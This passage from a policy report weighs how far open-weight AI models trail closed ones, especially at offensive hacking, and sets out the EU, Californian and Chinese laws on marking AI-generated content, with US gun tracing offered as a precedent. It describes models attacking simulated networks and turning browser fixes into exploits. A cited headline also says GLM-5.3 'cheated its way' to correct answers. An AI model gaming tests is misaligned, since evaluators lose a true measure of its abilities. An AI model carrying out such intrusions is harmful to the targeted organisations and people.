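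No 2026 count appears to divide AI misuse into hosted and self-hosted, or closed and open-weight. Providers publish figures only for their own services. Anthropic's 13,873 observations of malicious activity, for example, came from accounts using Claude, and no company has an equivalent view of people running Llama at home. Adding up the published cases would therefore overstate closed models' share of misuse. If hosted and self-hosted models each had 1,000 malicious users, and investigators caught 20% of the hosted users and 2% of the self-hosted ones, the public record would contain 200 hosted cases and 20 self-hosted cases.

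A fairer count would start with a random sample of intrusions or influence campaigns, whether or not anyone suspected AI. For each one, investigators would record the model and how it ran, though they would probably have to write "unknown" for most.

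## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An operation that needs abilities no open-weight model has must use a closed model, whose provider may have logs of the work. Attribution can therefore rely on providers for these operations until open-weight models catch up. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most recent estimates are between three and seven months.

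### Defining the lag

For an ability c, the lag is

$$L(c) = t_{\text{open}}(c) - t_{\text{closed}}(c)$$

where t_closed(c) is the date on which a closed model first reaches c, and t_open(c) is the date on which an open-weight model does. Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they use scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag using a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because Kimi was still the best open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it drops.

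Sixty-four days is also the shortest time operators had waited for any ability that Kimi newly made available for self-hosting. Closed models had passed the scores just below Kimi's by the day Fable 5.1 came out, and in some cases well before it.

The measured lag also depends on which release date a researcher uses. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in environments that Z.ai controlled. For attribution, the lag should be measured to the date the weights come out, because nobody outside the company can self-host the model before then.

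The lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only publicly available ones and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting unreleased models would lengthen the lag. But few operators can use an unreleased model, so for attribution it is better to measure the lag from the date of public release.

### Measurements of hacking and general ability

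The most detailed measurements concern hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

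The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because that test used only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match two much stronger closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

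AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. But when the institutes asked models to build attacks on known flaws in Chrome, the leading US models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

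Other researchers have used different methods. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one estimate of each model's ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, has a similar general index and a separate one for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on the hacking index.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated the gap between open and closed models by comparing the length of the tasks they complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The data came from METR, a research nonprofit, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. Lyptus Research, an AI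 safety firm, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
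| CAISI, July 2026 | Benchmarks in several fields | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking task | About 5.7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 93 days, or 64 when the weights came out |

CAISI's figures measure the time between the release of the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched and GLM-5.2's own release. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, but Epoch AI's two figures indicate a larger lag in hacking than overall. It is therefore unclear whether open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in other fields.

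### How the benchmark changes the answer

Even for one model, GLM-5.3, the lag could be almost anything from zero to eight months, depending on the hacking test. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own results. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, so there was no lag. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

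Anthropic also ran ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Mythos Preview dates from April, which implies a lag of four to five months.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By that comparison, GLM-5.3 could trail closed models by about eight months.

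Public benchmarks can overstate a model's ability because the model may have seen the problems, or the code they use, during training. In another of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software. Code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also draw on memorized code, so memorization does not necessarily make the lag look shorter. But models tuned more heavily for well-known tests will seem closer to the frontier than they are.

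There is some evidence that makers of open-weight models benefit more from public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* found that open models lagged by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. CAISI saw a similar pattern in software engineering. On a public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private one, which involves rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%.

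For unfamiliar work, the true lag may therefore be closer to eight months than four. But an attacker's work is often familiar to the model, because many targets run open-source software that models were trained on. A model that has memorized the code might find a real flaw in it faster.

Describing the gap in points or percentages adds to the confusion. In July Mozilla announced that open models were just 3% behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on one Artificial Analysis index, a difference of 28%. On the index Raschka used, also from Artificial Analysis, the same two models were only 8% apart. A gap measured in months is easier to compare and is also what a treaty negotiator needs.

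### The protected window in a five-year agreement

Suppose that two states sign a five-year agreement on the day a closed model first gains some ability they want to restrict. If open-weight models match it after L months, providers' logs could cover that ability for a share L/60 of the agreement. With AISI's range, this is

$$\frac{4}{60} \approx 7\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{7}{60} \approx 12\%$$

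For the other 53 to 56 months, an operator could use a downloaded model. When closed models improve again, providers' logs cover use of the new abilities for a while, but the old abilities remain available to anyone who has the files, because nobody can recall released weights.

An ability that first appears two years into the agreement has a window of the same length, followed by 29 to 32 months without cover. An ability that open-weight models already have on the day of signing has no window. The lag would have to be 30 months to cover half of the agreement, at least three times any estimate above.

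The 7–12% figure also holds only if investigators can get the logs of every closed model. But some closed models are not American. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max among that month's closed releases, and an American investigator might find Alibaba's records as hard to obtain as DeepSeek's. Operators can also use a closed model through a stolen account, in which case the logs name the wrong customer.

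AISI values the window because it gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers can run equally good models in private. A few months may be enough for some of that work, even if that is little help with attribution.

### Running the leading models

Running a leading open-weight model takes a lot of hardware as well as the weights. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them would take 20 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for serving the model lists 64 or more processors. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

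Most estimates of the lag ignore the limits of an operator's own hardware. Tom's Hardware points out that Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months compares models on hosted services, which supply the hardware. In Mozilla's data, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one processor scored 40. They trailed the leading closed model by 10 and 23 points, whereas the best open-weight model of any size trailed it by three. An operator with a single server therefore loses more capability by lacking a cluster than by not using a closed model.

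The lag is longer for models that run on home hardware, but not enormous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year or less.

Operators who want the best open-weight model but lack the hardware can pay a hosting company, which may keep logs, or rent a cluster, which leaves customer records. The low price of hosted open-weight models makes them tempting. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, one long attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

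Hardware requirements are not a problem for a government with its own data centre, so they give investigators more time against criminals and small groups than against the states that would sign an agreement.

### What could narrow the lag

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to make models more capable, such as training them to reason before they answer, and jumps ahead. Rivals then work out what it did and copy it. Cloutier and colleagues divide the years since 2022 into three such eras and find that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Three eras are few data points for a trend, and choosing the models and benchmarks to represent each one involves some judgement.

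Mozilla's data also suggest that the gap is closing. By its calculation, the length of task that open-weight models can manage doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If the lag is 4.4 months now, open-weight models would catch up after t months, where

$$\frac{t}{3.9} - \frac{t}{5.5} = \frac{4.4}{5.5}$$

This gives t ≈ 10.7, or the summer of 2027. The calculation assumes that both trends continue. That is doubtful if open-weight developers make much of their progress by copying closed models, because they would have less to copy as they caught up.

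An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line through the results of one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. Doubleword did not take the forecast entirely seriously and warned that a single benchmark captures only part of what models can do. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days.

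Operators might also make up for some of the lag by letting a cheaper model work for longer. In tests by Lyptus Research, giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens raised the length of hacking task it could manage from about 3 hours to 10.5. For the same money, an operator could use about 70 times as many tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro as with Claude Opus 4.5. Extra tokens would not help with every task, since a model that lacks the necessary skill may get stuck.

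### What could widen it

Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, and they may soon find it harder to keep up. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. One cause would be tighter US rules on renting advanced chips, which have reportedly led Z.ai to postpone releases. The other would be stronger defences against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. US officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, which several of the companies deny, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against the practice.

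Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general benchmarks than at building attacks. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have had few such examples to learn from. Mozilla describes the accusation against Moonshot as unproven, and Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. But if The Decoder is right, the filters that closed developers use to prevent misuse also lengthen the lag in the fields that matter most for an agreement.

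Developers of closed models increasingly restrict who can use such abilities. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards for hacking and biology than Fable 5.2, mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Like a short download list, this helps attribution by leaving fewer suspects to check.

Developers of open-weight models could also stop publishing their best work. Alibaba, which built much of its reputation on open-weight models, has kept Qwen4-Max closed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 was temporary, unlike the lasting limits at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used or modified the model once it was released.

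The lag depends heavily on whether a few companies publish their weights. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without weights from Chinese developers, the lag could therefore have been closer to six months than three, although PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral has also released the weights of a large new model. If every developer stopped publishing weights, the lag for new abilities would grow by a day each day, but operators would still have everything that Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 can do.

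### Which prohibited uses need a leading model

The lag matters only for uses that need more than open-weight models can do, and propaganda isn't one of them. CopyCop appears to have run on an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the lag stopped mattering for rewriting news articles long before anyone could have negotiated an agreement. The same is probably true of much fraud, which often needs only a fluent message in the victim's language.

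Whether an open-weight model is good enough for hacking depends on the target. AISI judged Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, poorly defended company networks on its own, once someone has given it a way in. GLM-5.3 can do more. Epoch AI reports that it turned published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The simulated networks in AISI's tests had no defenders, so a well-guarded target may still require a closed model. But an operator could use a closed model for the hardest step and a self-hosted model for the rest, and the closed model's provider would then have logs of only that step.

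Biological weapons are the most uncertain case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Neither result shows how much a model would help someone who still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. If the help is considerable, a lag of a few months would be particularly worrying, because self-hosted use of this kind may leave no outside evidence.

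## Laws that require AI-generated content to be marked

The European Union, California and China all require companies to mark AI-generated content. To comply, an open-weight developer may have to publish a model that marks its output, which would give investigators evidence they now lack. But the laws mainly target companies that offer AI to the public and do little about an anonymous person running a modified copy at home.

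| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of AI systems | Anyone who produces an AI system that is publicly accessible in California | Companies that offer AI generation to the public |
| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |
| Mark | Machine-readable | Hidden, with the provider, system and time of creation | Hidden, and often a visible or audible label too |
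| In force | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, with major changes on 30 September 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately for providers | Depends on other laws |

### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Marking and labelling of AI-generated content* lists cost and the state of the art as further considerations. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt, which would cover a spelling corrector but probably not a model that gives a news article a new political slant.

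Developers who release their systems under free and open-source licences must still meet this duty, because Article 2(12) exempts those systems from most of the Act but not from Article 50.

It is less clear whether a file of weights is a "system". According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A developer who publishes bare weights could therefore argue that the duty to mark falls on whoever builds a system with them. The preamble mentions that developers can build marks into the model, which would make compliance easier for everyone downstream, but Article 50(2) doesn't require it.

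Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even for free. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight image model and offers it as an app under a new name is therefore responsible for marking its images, however small the change to the weights. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself in the EU, so even a person who never shares the app could formally count as a provider.

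A separate test determines who becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need to train it on roughly five trillion to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on 10,000 articles of 700 tokens each takes seven million per pass. A hobbyist could easily become the provider of a system while staying far below the threshold for a model. This test governs duties such as documenting the model, but not the duty to mark AI-generated content.

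The EU has also published a code of practice to help companies comply. The final version came out on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Two weeks later, the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 were still a draft, with less than six weeks left before the duties took effect (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

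The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* states that signing it is voluntary. A developer who doesn't sign must still comply with Article 50, but can do so in another way.

Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which appears to describe an early draft, reports that the code expected developers of both models and finished systems to include machine-readable marking. This would matter a great deal for open weights, because only a mark built into the model itself is copied along with the file. Where marks are unreliable, as in text, the same version let providers rely on logs or on fingerprints (stored descriptions of each output that can later be compared with a suspicious text), but neither would help with a self-hosted model.

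### California

California's AI Transparency Act has changed twice since the legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms. (The Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) gives a start date one day too early.) The second change, SB 1000, took effect as soon as the governor signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

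The original Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned image generator now arguably has the same duties as a large company, including offering a free tool that checks whether an image came from the system. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that providers can use a suitable third-party tool instead of building one, which makes the requirement easier to meet than it sounds.

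The biggest gap for influence operations is text. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the law's definition of a covered system includes text generators, but its duties apply only to images, video and audio. The law would therefore not have required any marking of the articles CopyCop generated with its Llama model. The European marking rules differ from California's on text, although the chairs of the group that drafted them described the two as aligned.

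For other media, the hidden mark must include the provider, the system and its version, whether the system created or altered the content, the date and time, and a unique identifier, or link to a permanent website with these details. This requirement is hard to meet with open-weight models. A mark trained into the weights can identify a model, but it can't record when a private copy made an image, and the developer can't put that information on a website because it has no way of knowing it. Only separate software could add the date, and a self-hosting user can leave that software out.

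The Act requires the mark only "to the extent technically feasible", so a developer might argue that open weights allow only a fixed mark or none. It also requires marks to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. In published tests, watermarks embedded in model weights have not met that standard after fine-tuning.

SB 1000 also rewrote the rules on licences. The original version, which Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment* reproduces, made providers require by contract that licensees keep the marking capability. If a provider knew that a licensee had disabled it, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. Morrison Foerster describes the new procedure:

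1. The provider tells each licensee about its duties under the Act.
2. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee.
3. A licensee who receives the notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, including any copies, and to report back.
4. If the licensee fails to report, or reports that it has done neither, the provider tells California's attorney general.

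This could resolve a case in a week if the licensee is a business with an address. If the person who downloaded the model is anonymous, the procedure never begins. Providers also don't have to look for violations, because the final law requires them to act only on what they already know. While the bill was under discussion, the trade association TechNet complained that the bill left model developers to police their customers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

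From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also forbids platforms that offer weights or source code for download to "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't place the required marks. This is the rule most directly aimed at sites like Hugging Face. It presumably doesn't cover text-only models, since the Act requires no mark from them. The word "knowingly" also limits the rule, because a platform with more than three million repositories can't know what each model does, and the rule doesn't require it to find out. A complaint about a particular model would give the platform that knowledge.

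The penalty for model-hosting platforms is weak. Each day of a violation counts separately for providers, large online platforms and camera makers, but AB 853 does not include hosting platforms in that rule. A provider that broke the law for 30 days could owe $150,000. A hosting platform that offered one unmarked model for the same 30 days might owe $5,000, unless a court decided to count violations another way, such as by download.

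The law also exempts assistive technology, such as software that speaks for people who have lost their voice, until 2029. In June 2026 the bill's author had resisted an outright exemption, out of concern that bad actors would use it to avoid marking. The final law sets a $50,000 penalty for providers who falsely claim to qualify, as the provider of a voice-cloning model might.

### China

In March 2025, four Chinese government agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. The Measures and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025 and require two kinds of label.

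People can see or hear the first kind. The Measures require it for services that could confuse or mislead the public, such as chatbots, voice cloning and face generation. The standard specifies its form in detail. Lettering on an image, for example, must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side in height. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

The second kind is hidden in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the content. It states that AI made the content and gives the service provider's name or code and a reference number. The Measures also encourage companies to add watermarks but don't require them. Metadata is easy to lose when someone copies text out of a file or takes a screenshot of an image.

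The Measures forbid any organisation or individual to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or to provide tools that help others do so. This ban is broader than California's licence procedure because it covers people who have no contract with the developer. But someone who runs open weights with ordinary software gets unlabelled output, so there may be no label to delete.

The duty to add labels applies to companies that provide internet services in China, not to everyone who publishes a model. This limit matters outside China because so many leading open-weight models come from there. A company such as Z.ai has to label what its own chatbot produces for the Chinese public, but the Measures don't explicitly require it to build labels into weights that people download and run abroad.

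The Measures allow a company to supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The company must then record who received the content and keep those records for at least six months. These records give investigators more information than a label would, and Chinese authorities would have them for some of the users most likely to interest them. The Measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws for penalties.

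### One image model, from developer to anonymous user

Suppose a company in California publishes the weights of an image generator on Hugging Face, along with software that adds the hidden mark. A hobbyist in Germany fine-tunes the model, removes the marking software and uploads the result under a new name. An anonymous user downloads the new model, runs it on a home computer and posts fake photographs of a politician on social media.

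The developer has the clearest duties under Californian law. It must ensure that its system marks images, give people a way to check them and tell licensees about their obligations. In the EU, it probably also counts as the provider of a system, because it supplied working software with the weights. If it had published only the weights, it could argue that it had provided just a model. After release, the developer has to act only if it learns that an identifiable licensee has removed the mark.

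Hugging Face can host the original, but from January 2027 it must take down the derivative if it knows that the marks are missing. Removing it stops new downloads from the site, but existing copies and mirrors remain.

The hobbyist has arguably become a provider in both the EU and California, in the EU by offering a system under a new name and in California by producing one that people there can use. Most hobbyists probably don't know this. The German authorities could order the hobbyist to comply if they can work out who it is from a username and perhaps an email address. China's rules would apply only if the hobbyist also offered the generator as a service to people there.

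The anonymous user isn't a provider under California's law, because nobody else can use the private copy. The user may be a licensee, but the developer doesn't know that and can't send a notice. In the EU, Article 50(4) separately requires people who use AI to disclose deepfakes, unless the use is personal and non-professional. It also requires them to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties extend to users outside the EU if the output is used inside it, so they could apply to the people in Moscow who run CopyCop's French websites. But an operator who is hiding a whole campaign is unlikely to obey a labeling rule, and the authorities can't fine someone they haven't identified.

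The AI Act may not apply if the user works for a government, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A state accused of running a covert campaign could claim this exclusion, but it would have to admit to the campaign.

Finally, the photographs reach a social media site. From January 2027, California law will require large platforms to check uploads for standard provenance data and show users what they find. These photographs carry no mark, so the platform will find nothing to show, even though every company in the chain may have complied with the law.

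If the model generated text instead of images, California would impose no duties at any step, but the EU's duties would still apply. The hobbyist would therefore still have to mark the text.

### Informing the public and finding the operator

These laws are meant to tell the public whether content is AI-generated, not to catch covert operators. The Assembly committee summarises California's plan as labelling AI-generated content "fake", labelling much real content "real" and displaying both labels prominently online. In the longer version of his announcement, carried by EIN Presswire's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), Senator Becker concedes that transparency alone can't prevent election misinformation or fraud. Voters who want to know whether a photograph is genuine don't need to know who made it, but that is an investigator's main question.

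California deliberately keeps users' identities out of its marking system. The verification tool can't reveal personal information unless the person expressly agrees. SB 1000 also forbids providers to require more personal information for access to their AI systems than they strictly need to comply. This protects privacy, but a strict reading could leave providers with less information in their account records.

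A mark can still help with a hosted model because it gives the provider's name, a time and an identifier, so an investigator knows which company to ask and which request to look for. With a self-hosted model, even an intact mark would let the investigator trace the content only to the model's developer.

Marks can also make real content look AI-generated. The Assembly committee describes how someone can pass a real photograph through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for a watermark. An operator could use this to discredit a genuine photograph of a massacre, for example, and a government that treated every mark as proof of AI use would help the operator do so.

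### Whether unmarked content stands out

Marking laws could still help indirectly. If every law-abiding company marks its output, an unmarked image or model ought to look suspicious. But SB 1000's author worried that people would instead take unlabelled content to be authentic.

A simple calculation shows when each of them is right. Let a be the share of images that AI made, m the share of those that carry an AI mark, and r the share of real photographs that carry a mark from a camera. The probability that an unmarked image is AI-generated is

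$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{unmarked}) = \frac{a(1-m)}{a(1-m) + (1-a)(1-r)}$$

Suppose that AI made 40% of images. If nobody marks anything, an unmarked image has a 40% chance of being AI-generated. If AI companies mark 90% of AI-generated images and cameras mark none, that chance falls to about 6%. An unmarked image is then more likely to be authentic, which helps covert operators who leave their images unmarked. If cameras also mark 90% of real photographs, the chance returns to 40%, but only 10% of all images are now unmarked, so investigators have far fewer to examine and more reason to look closely at each one.

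Unmarked content will stand out only if real photographs are marked too. California's camera rules apply only to devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale there from 2028, and people keep old phones for years. No device can mark human-written text the way a camera can mark a photograph, so unmarked articles will remain normal.

Many platforms have removed metadata from uploads for ordinary technical reasons, so anyone with an unmarked image has an innocent explanation for the missing mark. From January 2027, California forbids large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data where it is feasible to keep it. That makes a missing mark somewhat more informative, although a screenshot can still remove a mark by accident.

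The case for making unmarked models conspicuous is stronger. Today an image generator that doesn't mark its output is unremarkable on Hugging Face. If major repositories remove such models, anyone who wants one will have to find it elsewhere or remove the marking from a model themselves. Fewer people will probably do so, and connecting a suspect to an unmarked copy would then be stronger evidence than it is today. If investigators establish by other means that AI made an unmarked image, they can also give less attention to models whose marks usually survive.

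The disadvantage is that smaller repositories may keep no useful download records, or may be in countries that won't share them. If a ban moved unmarked models from Hugging Face to anonymous file-sharing networks, investigators would have fewer suspects but would find it harder to identify them.

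## Firearm serial numbers as a precedent

Laws requiring marks on AI-generated content are new, but the United States has required serial numbers on newly made guns since 1968. Police there can usually trace a gun from a crime scene to its first retail buyer because companies must record where each numbered gun went. Nobody keeps such records for copies of an AI model.

### From the number to the buyer

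The National Tracing Center, part of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), carries out every American trace. ATF's *eTrace* (2025) and a later fact sheet, ATF (2026), describe the chain:

1. Police recover a gun and send ATF its markings, including the serial number.
2. ATF asks the manufacturer, or the importer if the gun is foreign, which company received it.
3. ATF follows the gun to that company, usually a wholesaler, and then to the shop that sold it.
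4. The shop looks up the sale and finds the form that the buyer filled in.

The form has the buyer's name and address, and the serial number is useful only as an index to the companies' records. Federal law forbids a central register of gun owners, so ATF has to contact the companies one after another.

A trace can therefore fail at any company along the way. If each company has a chance r of finding the right entry, and the gun passed through k companies, the chance of reaching the buyer is

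$$P = r^k$$

With three companies and r = 0.95, P is about 86%. With r = 0.9, it falls to 73%.

American law has two ways of keeping r high. First, a dealer who goes out of business must send its records to ATF within 30 days. ATF used these records to complete 46% of all traces requested in 2022 and 2023, according to its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. Second, ATF inspects dealers. Its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* reports 8,472 compliance inspections, of which 54% found no violations. The most common violation, with 40,763 instances, was failing to keep accurate, complete and timely records of guns coming in and going out.

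### How often tracing works

| Measure | Latest figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Trace requests | 654,879 | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Guns recovered in the US that ATF traced to a purchaser | 79.8% | 2023 |
| Median time from sale to recovery | 2.9 years | 2023 |
| Average time from sale to recovery | 7.14 years | 2024 |
| Traces that failed because the number was partial, incomplete or obliterated | 48,601 (2.5% of requests) | 2017–2021 |
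| Suspected privately made guns that police recovered and reported to ATF | 27,490 | 2023 |

The average time is much longer than the median because some guns are decades old when police find them. ATF's *Firearms Trace Data* warns that traced guns are not a random sample of the guns criminals use, and that some were never used in a crime.

Finding a gun's buyer often doesn't identify the criminal. Among guns that ATF traced to a purchaser in 2022 and 2023, the purchaser had the gun in only 13% of cases, someone else had it in 56%, and police did not know who had it in 31%. Even excluding the unknown cases, the purchaser had the gun only 19% of the time.

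The original purchaser's name is still a useful lead. After a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, ATF traced the rifle to its original purchaser. Agents were on their way to interview the purchaser when they identified the shooter from further intelligence. In the 2022 Highland Park shooting, the purchaser was the gunman. ATF chose these examples to argue that its tracing centre works, so they are not typical.

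More gun traces fail because of missing paperwork than because of damaged serial numbers. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) reports that, among traces that failed between 2017 and 2021, police had supplied incomplete or invalid information in 137,765 cases, dealers lacked the necessary record in 95,395, and the serial number was damaged in 48,601. The last figure probably understates how often criminals remove serial numbers, because police may not request a trace for a gun with no number to look up.

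Traces also reveal patterns that no single case would show. Among traced guns that police recovered in 2023 and dealers had sold in the previous 20 years, 22.0% were sold in 2022, though that year accounted for only 6.7% of sales. If thieves stole guns without regard to age, the mix of old and new guns they stole would be similar to the mix in overall sales. ATF concludes that a prominent source of crime guns is diversion without theft, such as straw purchases, in which a person buys a gun from a dealer for someone else.

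### The ban on removed numbers

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires licensed manufacturers and importers to put serial numbers on guns. A related provision, 18 U.S.C. 922(k), makes it a crime to knowingly possess a gun with a removed or altered number, if the gun has ever crossed a state or national border. A gun made before 1968 that never had a number is legal.

Randy Price challenged this ban after police found a handgun with an obliterated serial number in his car during a traffic stop. A district court agreed with him that the ban violated the constitutional right to bear arms. The full Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *United States v. Randy Price* (2024), holding that guns with removed numbers are not in common use for lawful purposes and so fall outside the right. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 31 March 2025, according to its docket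 for *Randy Price, Petitioner v. United States* (2024).

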